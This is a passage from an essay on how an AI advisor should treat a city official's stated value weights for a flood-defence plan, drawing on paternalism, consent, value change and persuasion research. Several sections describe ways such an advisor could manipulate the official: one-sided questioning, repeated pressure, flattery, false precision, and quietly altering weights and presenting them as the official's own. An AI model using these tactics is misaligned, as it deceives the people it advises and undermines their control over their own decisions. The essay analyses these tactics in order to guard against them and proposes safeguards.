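Now suppose the advisor notices that the official's weights imply a value of $8.3m per averted death, although the official told the council the figure was $15m. The official has had a long day and seems upset. The advisor says nothing about the difference, to spare them an awkward moment, and recommends Plan C.

This is the accepting stance, and it meets all three conditions of paternalism. The official supplied both figures and asked for advice, so they have a strong claim to be told that the figures conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts withholding information that a person has a right to as a clear case of interference. The advisor also withheld it without the official's consent and for the official's comfort. Asking about the conflict once would have met at most the second condition, lack of consent.

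Cholbi explains why an omission can be as paternalistic as an act. Someone who withholds information because they expect the other person to choose or feel better without it is still managing that person's decision, even though withholding it doesn't interfere with that person's reasoning.

Galley gives a different reason to be wary of silence. He imagines a professor who, on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, meets a pregnant waitress who believes that vaccine science is a government fraud. The professor has his evidence with him but says nothing, because he thinks she is incapable of weighing it. Galley considers this paternalistic, even though the professor isn't trying to help her, because he has decided that she can't be reasoned with. He should have assumed that she had made a mistake, as anyone can, and tried to explain it. An advisor would repeat the professor's error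 if it explained ranges to users who write like engineers but accepted everyone else's weights without comment.

Most silence doesn't imply a judgment that the other person can't cope. David could have kept quiet because he was in a hurry, and Galley would see no insult in that. An advisor can likewise leave out a conflict between $8.3m and $8.5m because it makes no difference to the plan, or say nothing because the official asked it not to comment.

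### Which values count as the principal's own

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *weak* paternalists, who would interfere only with poorly chosen means, from *strong* paternalists, who would also interfere with mistaken ends. A weak paternalist might make people wear seatbelts if they care more about safety than convenience, but would leave alone a motorcyclist who really prefers the wind in his hair to safety.

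It is hard to tell whether a weight is a means or an end. Correcting a weight of 0.5 helps the official get what they want if the number is a clumsy attempt to express what they care about, but it replaces their values if the number is exactly what they care about. The advisor therefore needs to know which values are the official's own. These could be the stated weights, the weights the official reaches after reflection, or the weights of the person the official would like to be, such as a mayor who always puts safety first.

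In the 1980s, the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and perfectly rational version of them would want their actual self to want. In his example, a traveler called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. An ideal Lonnie would know this and want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The ideal Lonnie has to advise the actual one instead of choosing for himself, because he isn't thirsty and has different needs.

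Lonnie's case is easy because only a medical fact is missing. David Sobel objected in the 1990s that full information about a whole life would have to include what it is like to live each alternative, and that one person may be unable to take in all of them. For example, part of living in a closed religious community is not knowing any other life, and an ideal self who has tried everything can't experience that. Sobel also pointed out that this ideal self might view the actual person's limited life with horror, as many people view living with severe brain damage, and might even think death preferable.

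Connie Rosati, writing at about the same time, questioned the ideal self's authority. Learning that much would change a person's character, so the ideal self might be a stranger whose opinions the actual person has no reason to care about. For the ideal self to have authority, the actual person must have some reason to accept its point of view as their own, beyond the fact that it knows more.

These objections count against an advisor that claims to know what the official "would want if fully informed", because nobody can check this and the official may not recognize the person it describes. They don't make it wrong to give the official more facts.

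### Looking for a rational person underneath

When people's choices contradict each other, many behavioral economists treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in a shell of faulty psychology, and they see no psychological reason to believe such an agent exists.

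One of their examples is a 1990 experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who first received the mug and could then sell it valued it at $7.12. Already having the mug seems a bad reason to value it more than twice as highly, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front. They give him perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control, and call the result SuperReasoner. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how good the cake will taste. Even so, he may not be able to work out by reasoning alone how to weigh health against pleasure, and if he can't, Joe has no hidden preference to discover.

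If the flood official formed both the $8.3m and the $15m while answering questions, the official may likewise have had no right price in mind beforehand. Infante and colleagues accept, however, that some errors are uncontroversial, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. Misunderstanding what a weight means is closer to that kind of error, so an advisor can still correct it.

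*The Econ within or the Econ above* tries to preserve the economists' approach without assuming an inner agent. It defines a person's corrected preferences as those of the most similar possible version of that person whose attitudes are all consistent. But several consistent versions may be equally similar. One version of the official keeps the $15m and chooses Plan A, while another keeps the stated weights and chooses Plan C. To address problems of this kind, the paper adds assumptions about what is good for people. An advisor that did the same would again be judging what is good for the official.

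The official's own revision is a better way to decide between them. The weights an official chooses after reflection deserve more authority than the ones first stated because the official chose them knowing what they imply, whether or not they match priorities the official already held. But if the advisor presses until the official gives in, the final weights are no better than the first ones.

### Lang's Anchoring Problem

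A person's values will change over the years they use an AI advisor. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) discusses personal AI advisors that keep one model of the user as they are and another of who they want to become, and give advice that narrows the gap. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between the user's old and new values the *Anchoring Problem*. An advisor can "drop anchor" and keep to the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" and follow the user's current values.

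Lang's example is a lapsed vegetarian whose host offers her meat. The advisor reminds her that she wants to be a vegetarian, and she answers that this isn't who she is. There are three possible explanations:

1. The advisor's models of her were wrong.
2. Her values have changed.
3. She still believes that eating meat is wrong, but finds it hard to live by that belief and is making excuses.

An advisor that always sticks to a user's earlier values will be wrong if they have changed, and one that always accepts her new ones will be wrong if she is making excuses. Lang proposes *co-reasoning*, in which the advisor and the user work out together what has happened. The advisor contributes its record of her past behavior, and she contributes what she knows about her own life and feelings. Both have to give reasons, but she only has to defend the claim that her values have changed, not the new values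 themselves. She needs stronger reasons if the change is sudden, large and poorly explained. If the evidence remains unclear, the advisor leaves its models unchanged for now.

Co-reasoning is better than either fixed rule, and asking whether a value has changed is less intrusive than asking the user to justify it. Co-reasoning is weakest when the user can't convince the advisor. Lang says the advisor doesn't veto her decision but won't update its models, so its advice continues to serve values she has disowned. This disadvantages people who can't put their reasons into words, as did asking students to explain their taste in posters. Lang accepts that someone may have no clear answer to why they feel differently today.

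Lang suggests that feeling torn or guilty is some evidence of an excuse, and that feeling detached from an old value is some evidence of real change. He admits that these signs can mislead. Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery because he believes it is wrong, and an advisor that took his guilt as a sign of weakness would have sent him back to his old principles.

An advisor could keep most of the benefit by letting the burden of proof affect what it says but not whose weights it uses. If the official lowers the weight on wetland from 0.2 to 0.1 overnight, the advisor can mention the change once and ask whether something happened. It should then calculate with 0.1, whatever the answer.

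### Can a Socratic advisor be neutral?

Some philosophers have proposed "Socratic" AI advisors, which would help people reason by asking questions, without promoting particular values. Lang doubts that such an advisor could be completely neutral about values, or that Socrates was, because something has to determine which questions and objections a questioner raises.

An advisor's choice of questions involves values. Asking a flood official about deaths but never about wetland implies a view of what matters, even if the advisor never states it. But an advisor can be more or less neutral. In a case test, asking about a low price as well as a high one removes much of the bias, and the advisor can tell the official how it picks its questions.

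Lang prefers a personalized advisor to one that pretends to be neutral, but personalization has its own bias. An advisor that bases its questions on the user's history will mostly ask about departures from that history, so it will ask few questions of someone who has never changed their mind, even if it should ask more.

### Experiences that change what people value

The discussion so far assumes that people can judge their values by thinking about them, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices don't allow this. People can't know what it is like to have a child until they have one, and having one may also change what they care about. Beforehand, they can't properly assess how much they will value life as a parent, and they don't know whether to use their current preferences or the ones they will have as a parent.

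Suppose the house buyer is expecting her first child and still gives the garden twice the weight of the commute. The advisor could ask how much an hour at home in the evening will be worth to her next year, but she could only guess. The advisor can tell her what other new parents say, which is useful evidence about the average parent but weaker evidence about her. Paul suggests that people facing a choice like having a child ask themselves whether they want to discover the new life and the new preferences that come with it. That is a reasonable question about having a child, but it doesn't help much in choosing a house.

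A year later, the buyer says the garden hardly matters and the commute is unbearable. Lang would accept a transformative experience as a good enough reason for a sudden change of values, so his advisor should update its models. But people also come out of cults and addictions with new values, which they may endorse just as sincerely. The old and new selves reject each other's values, so asking either one won't settle whose values have authority.

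The advisor doesn't always have to choose between a person's earlier and later preferences. If the buyer can rent for a year first, she can choose a house using the preferences she will have when she lives there. The leukemia patient with a grandchild on the way couldn't postpone her decision. When a decision can't wait, the advisor should normally follow the person's present preferences and mention the earlier ones, because the earlier self can no longer answer questions or learn anything new. But if the advisor sees strong signs that a drug or another person is controlling the decision, it has reason to doubt that the choice is voluntary, which is the only doubt a soft paternalist would act on.

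### Consent given in advance

The simplest way to avoid paternalism is to ask permission. Before the official sets any weights, the advisor could ask whether to point out conflicts always, only when they would change the recommended plan, or never. If the official agrees to have conflicts pointed out, the second condition no longer holds. Cholbi thinks consent removes the charge of paternalism even when the advisor believes its judgment is better, because the official used their own judgment in agreeing.

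The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the view that interference is justified if people would agree to it, given suitable knowledge and motivation. An advisor has little need to guess what the official would agree to when it can ask the official directly.

Real consent can also be withdrawn. The official may agree to checks on Monday and say on Friday, "Skip the checks, just give me the answer." Psychiatric patients sometimes sign *Ulysses contracts*, which authorize doctors to treat them by force during a later crisis. Cholbi accepts that such force isn't paternalistic. But those contracts apply when the patient is no longer competent, whereas the official on Friday is merely busy. The advisor can remind the official of Monday's agreement, but should then follow Friday's instruction. If the official wants a firmer arrangement, they can ask for one explicitly, for example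 by telling the advisor to insist on a check before any plan goes to the council.

People may also agree to something they don't understand. Lang points out that it is hard to predict how a personalized advisor will behave, so a user can't know exactly what influence they are accepting. Someone who says yes to "May I question your priorities?" could get one question or months of pressure. Permission is worth more if it covers a specific kind of question and the official can withdraw it at any time. Permission to ask questions doesn't cover misleading ones. Lang also sets an outer limit on consent. He compares handing all one's value judgments to a dictatorial AI with selling oneself into slavery, which Mill thought nobody could validly do.

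Finally, the wrong person may give the consent. If the city's IT department turns on "reflective mode" for everyone, the official hasn't agreed to anything. The city may still require the check to protect residents from careless decisions, as it requires a second signature on large payments. That isn't paternalism, because the check isn't for the official's own good. But the city should then tell its officials that the check is compulsory, and the advisor shouldn't present it as help they asked for.

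## How each stance can manipulate

If an advisor presents a compulsory check as help the official asked for, it misleads the official about whose idea the check was. This goes beyond paternalism to *manipulation*, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. Philosophers disagree about exactly what counts as manipulation, and their disagreement matters because an advisor can change someone's weights without saying anything false.

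### Accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that manipulation doesn't always bypass a person's reasoning, because someone who gives in to a guilt trip has still thought about what to do. The simplest account, that manipulation literally bypasses reasoning, better fits subliminal advertising. If that worked as people imagine, it would change what shoppers buy without giving them anything to think about.

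Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. This covers misdirection but leaves out nagging, which is hard to miss. Robert Noggle defined it in 1996 as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to those states. He applies this to attention too, so someone can be manipulated into concentrating on something that matters little without believing anything false. Joel Rudinow defines manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness, which includes nagging someone who can't hold out.

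Most of these accounts assume that the manipulator has intentions, which a language model may lack. Michael Klenk, who criticizes the trickery account in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, holds that manipulators need only influence people without caring whether their method reveals good reasons. A company would fit this description if it trained a model to earn high ratings and never checked how the model earned them.

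| Account | Reflective stance | Accepting stance |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Rarely applies, since questions make the official think | Slipping altered weights past the official |
| Hidden influence | Asking questions that all lean one way | Returning altered weights as the official's own |
| Trickery | Presenting the advisor's opinion as the official's deeper value | Presenting a casual remark as a precise measurement |
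| Exploiting a weakness | Repeating a challenge until a tired official yields | Flattering the official into not checking |
| Carelessness | Asking whatever tends to change people's weights | Saying whatever tends to earn good ratings |

### Fair questions that all push one way

Suppose an advisor favors safer plans but never argues for them. It asks the official the three questions on the left and leaves out the three on the right.

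| Question the advisor asks | Question it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Plan C averts 16 fewer deaths than Plan A. Can you accept that? | Plan A costs $90m more than Plan C and keeps none of the wetland. Can you accept that? |
| You told the council $15m per averted death. Should the weights reflect that? | You refused to spend $9m on a hospital unit that would have averted one death. Should the weights reflect that? |
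| Would the city pay $34m to avert three more deaths? | Would the city refuse to pay $20m to avert three more deaths? |

After each of the three questions on the left, the official raises the dollar value of an averted death by $1m, taking it from $8.3m to $11.3m. If the weights on cost and wetland keep the same ratio to each other, the weight on deaths rises from 0.50 to 0.53, then 0.55, then 0.58. Plan B moves into first place after the first question, and Plan A replaces it after the third.

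All three questions are accurate, and a careful colleague might ask any of them. The official could have refused to change anything. But none of the questions gives the official a reason to lower the weight on deaths.

The effect is easier to see across many cities. Suppose 1,000 cities start with the same table and weights, and each question independently has a 30% chance of adding $1m to the price. The average price then rises by $0.9m, and about 657 cities abandon Plan C (1 − 0.7³ = 0.657), 27 of them for Plan A. If the advisor also asked the questions on the right, and each had a 30% chance of subtracting $1m, the average price wouldn't change, but about 326 cities would still abandon Plan C.

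The advisor can also exploit the order of the cases, for example by asking about $60m first so that $34m looks modest.

One-sided questioning is manipulation on the hidden-influence account if the official can't tell that the questions all lean the same way, and an official who sees only one conversation has little chance of noticing. It also fits Noggle's account, because the official ends up paying too much attention to deaths and too little to everything else. It doesn't bypass the official's reasoning, though, since the official thinks about every answer.

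An advisor has to ask about something, so its questions may unavoidably steer people to some extent, but this doesn't justify choosing questions in order to steer them. Defenders of "nudges", which steer people through the way a choice is set up, similarly argue that some influence is unavoidable. The Encyclopedia answers them with the example of a crowded subway train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

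The advisor might also argue that Plan A averts 16 more deaths than Plan C. Many philosophers accept that good consequences can outweigh the wrong of manipulation, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Even then, an honest method would be better if one were available, and the advisor can say openly that it thinks deaths deserve a weight of 0.65.

### Repetition and "deeper" values

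If the advisor asks about the $15m four times and the official finally says "fine, make it 0.6", the influence was open, but it is still manipulation under the accounts based on pressure and weakness. Cholbi adds that people whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values.

However, the Encyclopedia doubts that persistent rational argument is manipulation, even when it is unwelcome. A reasonable test is whether the repeated question contains anything new. The advisor has a reason to ask again if the engineers have revised their estimate for Plan B, but not if the official has merely grown more tired.

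An advisor can also present its own opinion as the official's: "You have always put lives first, so 0.5 can't be what you really want." The official can't check this, and disagreeing means rejecting a compliment. If the advisor instead says "You chose the safer option in seven of your last ten memos," the official can look up the memos and explain why this case isn't like them.

Some evidence suggests that people accept an AI system's account of their values too readily. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in Britain help design agents that would speak for them about household energy. A language model described each person from their survey answers. In an interview, the person corrected the description and compared the agent's answers with their own in three scenarios. If the answers differed too much, the researcher updated the description and ran the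 test again. By the end, ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

People and their agents then separately answered questions about five new scenarios, and their agreement ranged from almost complete to almost none. People sometimes chose neither option, but the agents never did. One scenario proposed charging electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favor and the person against, a pattern nobody could spot from a single agent.

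Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". He suggests that participants trusted their agents because most had seen the tests end well, had helped to make the agents, and recognized themselves in statements vague enough to fit many people. But the study had no comparison group with ready-made agents, so it can't show that helping with the design caused the trust. People's views on unfamiliar subjects also vary, which may explain some of the disagreements.

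Some participants adopted their agent's answer. One man who had opposed automated control of his appliances realized he objected only to control by other people, which looks like a real clarification. Another participant had wanted a discount energy tariff to depend on the time of use, partly so people wouldn't "just sit and watch your TV all day". The agent instead stressed how hard it can be for households to change when they use energy, and the participant said it had captured everything they would want. It's hard to say whether that agent had found a deeper value or supplied a more presentable one.

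### Flattery, false precision and altered weights

An advisor that never questions the official can still manipulate them. It might call the official's weights "exceptionally well balanced", which makes the official less likely to check them. Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree with users *sycophancy*. An advisor that behaves like the flattering chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment appears to defer to the official while making them more confident in their first impression.

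*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) compared sycophancy with persuasion in voice conversations and found that every AI condition shifted opinions relative to a control group. On a scale from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"), the "not far enough" condition moved opinions down by 0.96 points, and the "too far" condition moved them up by 0.38. These figures measure opinions about an issue, so they don't show how praise affects the care people take in setting their weights.

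The advisor can also give a passing remark more authority than it deserves. Suppose the official says, "Safety is about half of it, I suppose." The advisor records 0.50 and reports that Plan C beats Plan B by 0.57 to 0.55. If the official would have been equally happy with any weight from 0.45 to 0.60, any of the three plans could come out ahead. The scores are correct, but their two decimal places may lead the council to treat a guess as a measurement.

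The most direct way to manipulate is to change the official's weights and present the new ones as the official's own. The official gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, but the report lists "your weights: 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16". Rounding to Saaty's scale produced this second set, which puts Plan B first.

Experiments on *choice blindness* suggest the official might not notice. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey of moral opinions and used a magic trick to reverse some of their answers. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of two. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier.

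An altered answer can also change what a person wants. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) summarizes earlier experiments in which people unknowingly received the option they had rejected. They made up reasons for choosing it and, seconds later, liked it more. An official who explains the altered 0.54 to a colleague may therefore come to believe in it.

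None of these experiments involved weights. People may remember an exact number better than an opinion, but a change from 0.50 to 0.54 is much smaller than a reversal. Researchers could test whether people notice such a change by adapting the design of *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), in which 50 people compared pairs of texts, explained their preferences, and sometimes saw the text they had rejected presented as their choice.

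### How far AI systems can move opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI systems are when instructed to persuade. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. In three experiments, people rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points, elite debaters by 8.3 and professional canvassers by 6.9.

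The AI's advantage seems to come from giving more information. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the system did no better than debaters who had trained against AI.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Hackenburg and colleagues' results make this distinction harder to apply, because being able to inspect reasons does little to protect people if they can't tell which ones are false. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied.

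Among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

Covert persuasion was much weaker than open persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

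Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's persuasive power in studies has not carried over to the real world.

This is less reassuring for advice about weights. An official who sets weights with an advisor has chosen a long conversation about that subject. One-sided questioning there falls between the two experimental conditions, because the official knows the subject but not the advisor's aim. The official may also have weaker views about the price of an averted death than most people have about a familiar policy. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI's advantage over humans was slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue.

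However, the AI systems in these experiments had instructions to change people's minds, and nobody measured the effect of questions. The results therefore don't show that asking about weights is dangerous, or how much a question would change them. If persuasion depends mainly on the number of claims, a single neutral question should have much less effect than a message with eleven reasons for a higher weight. The results do suggest keeping questions short and putting few claims in them.

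The fading of the effect doesn't protect the city much either, since the influence only has to last until the council votes.

### Why rewarding satisfaction invites manipulation

An advisor can manipulate even if nobody wants it to, because a company that rewards satisfied users gives its model two ways to succeed. Let w₁ be the weights that the official holds after the conversation. Training for satisfaction roughly means choosing advice that maximizes

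V(a; w₁)

where a is the recommended plan. The advisor can raise this number by finding a better plan, but also by changing w₁. With the original weights, the best plan scores 0.57. If the official moves to equal weights, Plan C scores 0.70, although no plan has improved. If the official puts all the weight on wetland, Plan C scores a perfect 1.00, and Plan A does the same if all the weight is on deaths.

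The incentive therefore favors simple priorities that some available plan can satisfy completely, whatever the goal. A score isn't the same as satisfaction, but an official who no longer cares about Plan C's weaknesses will probably be happier with a recommendation to build it.

People's preferences can shift without anyone arguing for the change. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people had five-minute conversations with an AI system over 28 days. The share who wanted AI for personal conversations rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who wanted humans fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. A company that counted satisfied users would see the increase as a success, whether or not the people were better off.

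Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people's satisfaction alone isn't enough to tell whether a system respects their preferences or shapes them. They build on a 2024 model by Carroll and colleagues that treats preferences as part of the world that an AI system can change. In that model, learning from demonstrations favors people's early preferences, while training on their ratings of a system favors the preferences they have after using it. The second method creates the incentive to change w₁.

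Judging advice by the original weights would remove this incentive but would also preserve any mistakes in them. Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter test, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences in the model. Suppose the official would choose Plan C without help, but with help corrects a misunderstanding and adopts weights that favor Plan A. The old weights still rank A last, so helping the official switch fails the test. As Kanwal and Tran note, doing nothing always passes, so the test would often favor it.

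Their own proposal lets preferences change but limits how they change. One limit, *bounded influence*, compares a person's expected preferences θ at each time t under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δₜ = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

Here d measures distance. The policy is acceptable only if no single Δₜ exceeds a set maximum and the sum of all Δₜ stays within a budget. In the example with 1,000 cities, comparison with a baseline that asked no questions would reveal the average increase of $0.9m. But Δₜ compares averages, so a policy that pushed half of the cities up and half down could pass. A tight budget would also prevent an official who has misunderstood the formula from making a large and justified correction. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the setting, and suggest a human tutor as a possible one for education.

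A second limit, *reflective endorsement*, requires that people, looking back at the end, still approve of what happened. This would count against an advisor that wore the official down, if the official later regretted giving in. But the person looking back has preferences the system helped form, so the most successful manipulation would pass. Another limit, that the system must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate, wouldn't stop one-sided questioning, since the questions contain nothing false. Kanwal and Tran present these limits as a starting point and leave most of the measurements to later research.

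### Safeguards

The natural remedy for one-sided questioning is to scrutinize equally the weight a person gives each priority. This extends the balanced pair of cases to every question the advisor asks. A company can test the result by randomizing the questions, as it could with balanced arguments.

Equal scrutiny should mean applying the same rule to every weight, not spending equal time on each. The advisor should fix the rule before it sees the numbers. The rule might be to ask about any range that the official hasn't confirmed. If the official has misunderstood the range of costs but understands the other two ranges, the advisor may then ask more about cost, but not because it wants cost to matter less. Asking equally hard questions about all three would waste time and might create doubts where none are justified.

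The advisor can also explain why it is asking, for example, "I am asking because you told the council $15m." The official can then object to the reason as well as answer the question. Giving the reason doesn't necessarily weaken the advisor's influence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI system tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. Telling them beforehand that it would try to persuade them didn't detectably reduce the effect, but instructing the AI to avoid evidence and reasoned counterarguments reduced it considerably.

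That is partly good news, because influence that survives disclosure doesn't depend on secrecy. But disclosure won't protect the official from false claims they can't recognize. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence for preparing people in advance. For the flood plan, a link to the engineers' estimate would probably help more than a general warning, because it lets someone check the specific claim.

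A record of changes is the best defense against altered weights. It should show the official's original words, every set of weights, who proposed each change, and the question that came before it. Hall and colleagues' trick worked because it altered the survey itself, so people who looked back at their answers saw the wrong ones. The advisor therefore shouldn't be able to edit the record, and the official should see the old and new weights side by side. An auditor can also use records from many cities to find one-sided questioning. The record won't show what the official was thinking, so changes accepted out of fatigue can look orderly.

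Finally, the advisor can ask the official to confirm the weights later, without repeating its arguments. A week's delay before the council votes would give the official time to recover from fatigue and talk to colleagues. It wouldn't remove all temporary influence, since researchers have detected effects of AI persuasion months later. Sound lessons can also fade, so if the official changes the weights back, the advisor should ask why before treating either set as better.

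Confirmation has the same weakness as reflective endorsement if the advisor has changed what the official wants. It helps to have a colleague ask for confirmation and to let the official read all the questions that led to the new weights. An official who sees that all three questions concerned deaths can ask for the three that the advisor left out.

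## When a question is worth asking, and how to ask it

Even a fair set of questions takes up the official's time, and some of the answers could not change which plan the city builds. The advisor can vary the weights before it asks anything to find out which answers those are.

### How far the weights have to move

If cost and wetland keep their ratio of 3 to 2 and w is the weight on deaths, the plans score:

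A = w

B = 0.5 + 0.1w

C = 0.94 − 0.74w

C and B tie when w is about 0.524 ($9.2m per averted death), and B and A tie at about 0.556 ($10.4m). The advisor can vary each of the other two weights in the same way, keeping the ratio between the two unvaried weights fixed.

| Weight varied | Stated | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.50 | above 0.556 | 0.524 to 0.556 | below 0.524 |
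| Cost | 0.30 | below 0.222 | 0.222 to 0.263 | above 0.263 |
| Wetland | 0.20 | below 0.111 | 0.111 to 0.167 | above 0.167 |

All three stated weights are within 0.04 of a point where the recommendation changes, so an ordinary error in any of them could change it. If an official had given deaths a weight of 0.3, that weight would have to rise by three-quarters before Plan C lost. The advisor would then need a reason to suspect a large error, such as a misunderstood range, before asking about it.

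A question does little to help the decision if every plausible answer leaves the same plan ranked first. It may still be useful if the council will want an explanation or the city intends to reuse the weights next year, but neither is a reason to delay the recommendation.

### What an answer is worth

Passing the sensitivity test shows only that an answer could matter. To estimate how much it matters, the advisor has to guess what the official would conclude after reflection. Suppose the official has a 60% chance of settling on $8.3m per averted death and a 40% chance of settling on $15m, the figure the official gave the council. Suppose also that keeping all 500 hectares is worth $67m either way, as the stated weights imply.

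The advisor can then put a dollar value on each plan by comparing it with an imaginary plan that costs $200m, averts no deaths and keeps no wetland. At $8.3m per death averted, Plan C is worth $190m, made up of $33m for the four deaths it averts, $90m for the money it saves and $67m for the wetland it keeps.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth at $8.3m per death (60%) | $167m | $183m | $190m |
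| Worth at $15m per death (40%) | $300m | $263m | $217m |
| Expected worth | $220m | $215m | $201m |

An advisor that accepts the stated weights recommends Plan C, with an expected worth of $201m. If it asks first, the city builds C when the answer is $8.3m and A when the answer is $15m, which gives 0.6 × $190m + 0.4 × $300m = $234m. Decision analysts define the value of information as the gain over the best choice available without it:

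value of asking = Σ p(s) × maxₐ V(a, s) − maxₐ Σ p(s) × V(a, s)

Here s is the official's considered value, p(s) is its probability, and V(a, s) is the worth of plan a under s. The best choice without asking is Plan A, at $220m, so asking is worth $14m.

Plan A is the best choice without asking, even though Plan C is more likely to be right, because wrongly building C loses $83m, compared with $23m for A. But an advisor that recommended A on these grounds would be replacing the official's weights with its own guess about them, without the official's agreement. If the advisor rules this out, its alternative to asking is to recommend Plan C, and asking is then worth $33m.

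The 40% is a guess, and experiments on revision give no single rate to replace it, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure. Compared with accepting the stated weights, asking is worth about $4m even if the chance of $15m is only 5%, and about $0.8m if it is 1%. Either amount easily justifies taking two minutes of an official's time. But if a better choice of office printer would be worth $30 to the buyer and a question has a 10% chance of leading to it, the question is worth only $3, and the annoyance of being asked may outweigh that.

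### Where the calculation can go wrong

The $14m figure depends on the official answering accurately and then building the plan that fits the answer. If the answer matched the official's considered value only 80% of the time, following it would be worth about $225m, and the gain over choosing A outright would shrink to $5m. Below about 70%, following the answer would be worse than choosing A. The calculation also treats a dollar as equally valuable to the official in both cases and includes only two prices, $8.3m and $15m.

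A question can also change the answer. Suppose that 30% of officials whose considered value is $8.3m switch to $15m merely because the advisor mentioned the council. They build Plan A and lose $23m by their own standards, which reduces the value of asking from $14m to about $10m. For a decision this large, the risk of influencing the answer matters much more than the time it takes to ask.

Fatigue matters mainly because it affects later questions. Some people seem to have quit the Swiss wastewater survey because of its checks, and an official who gives up after nine harmless questions never reaches the one whose answer decides between A and C. The advisor should therefore ask that question first.

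The most doubtful assumption is that reflection reveals a value the official already has. If the official has no settled price and forms one while answering, the 60% and 40% are only predictions of what the official will say under a particular wording, and a different wording could reverse them. Asking may still be worthwhile, because it lets the official choose a price knowing what depends on it. But the $14m doesn't measure that benefit, and an advisor shouldn't use it to justify pressing for an answer.

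### Learning preferences by conversation

Formal work on AI advice makes the same assumption. Huang and Ouyang, in *Soft Information, Hard Decisions*, model an investor who suits either stocks or bonds but doesn't know which. The investor gives stocks a probability p, and the AI advisor gives them p̂. The advisor knows the right target for each type, θ₁ and θ₀, and recommends a blend:

m = p̂θ₁ + (1 − p̂)θ₀

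If the two probabilities differ, the investor has to work out what the recommendation would have been without the advisor's mistake. The loss from doing so is:

(p − p̂)² / (p̂² + (1 − p̂)²)

With p at 0.8, an advisor at 0.5 causes a loss of 0.18. Conversation reduces the gap because each exchange gives both sides a noisy signal of the investor's type. Talking takes effort, so the investor continues only while p lies between a lower and an upper threshold, and stops when sure enough either way. Similarly, in the flood case, the official's price matters most when it might lie on either side of $9.2m or $10.4m.

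Huang and Ouyang tested the model on 500 investor profiles from an American survey of household finances. GPT-5 played both the advisor and the investor, and an 11-question form from the investment company Vanguard supplied the correct answers. The simulated investors' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 85.4% during the questions, and only to 87.0% after they saw the recommendation. If people behave similarly, most of the benefit of an advisor's questions comes from what people learn by answering them. Advisors with access to the whole conversation also did better than those with access to only the last exchange (88.3% against 83.5%).

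These results can't show that questions reveal real people's preferences. A language model wrote the answers, and the form fixed each investor's preference in advance, so the conversation couldn't have created it.

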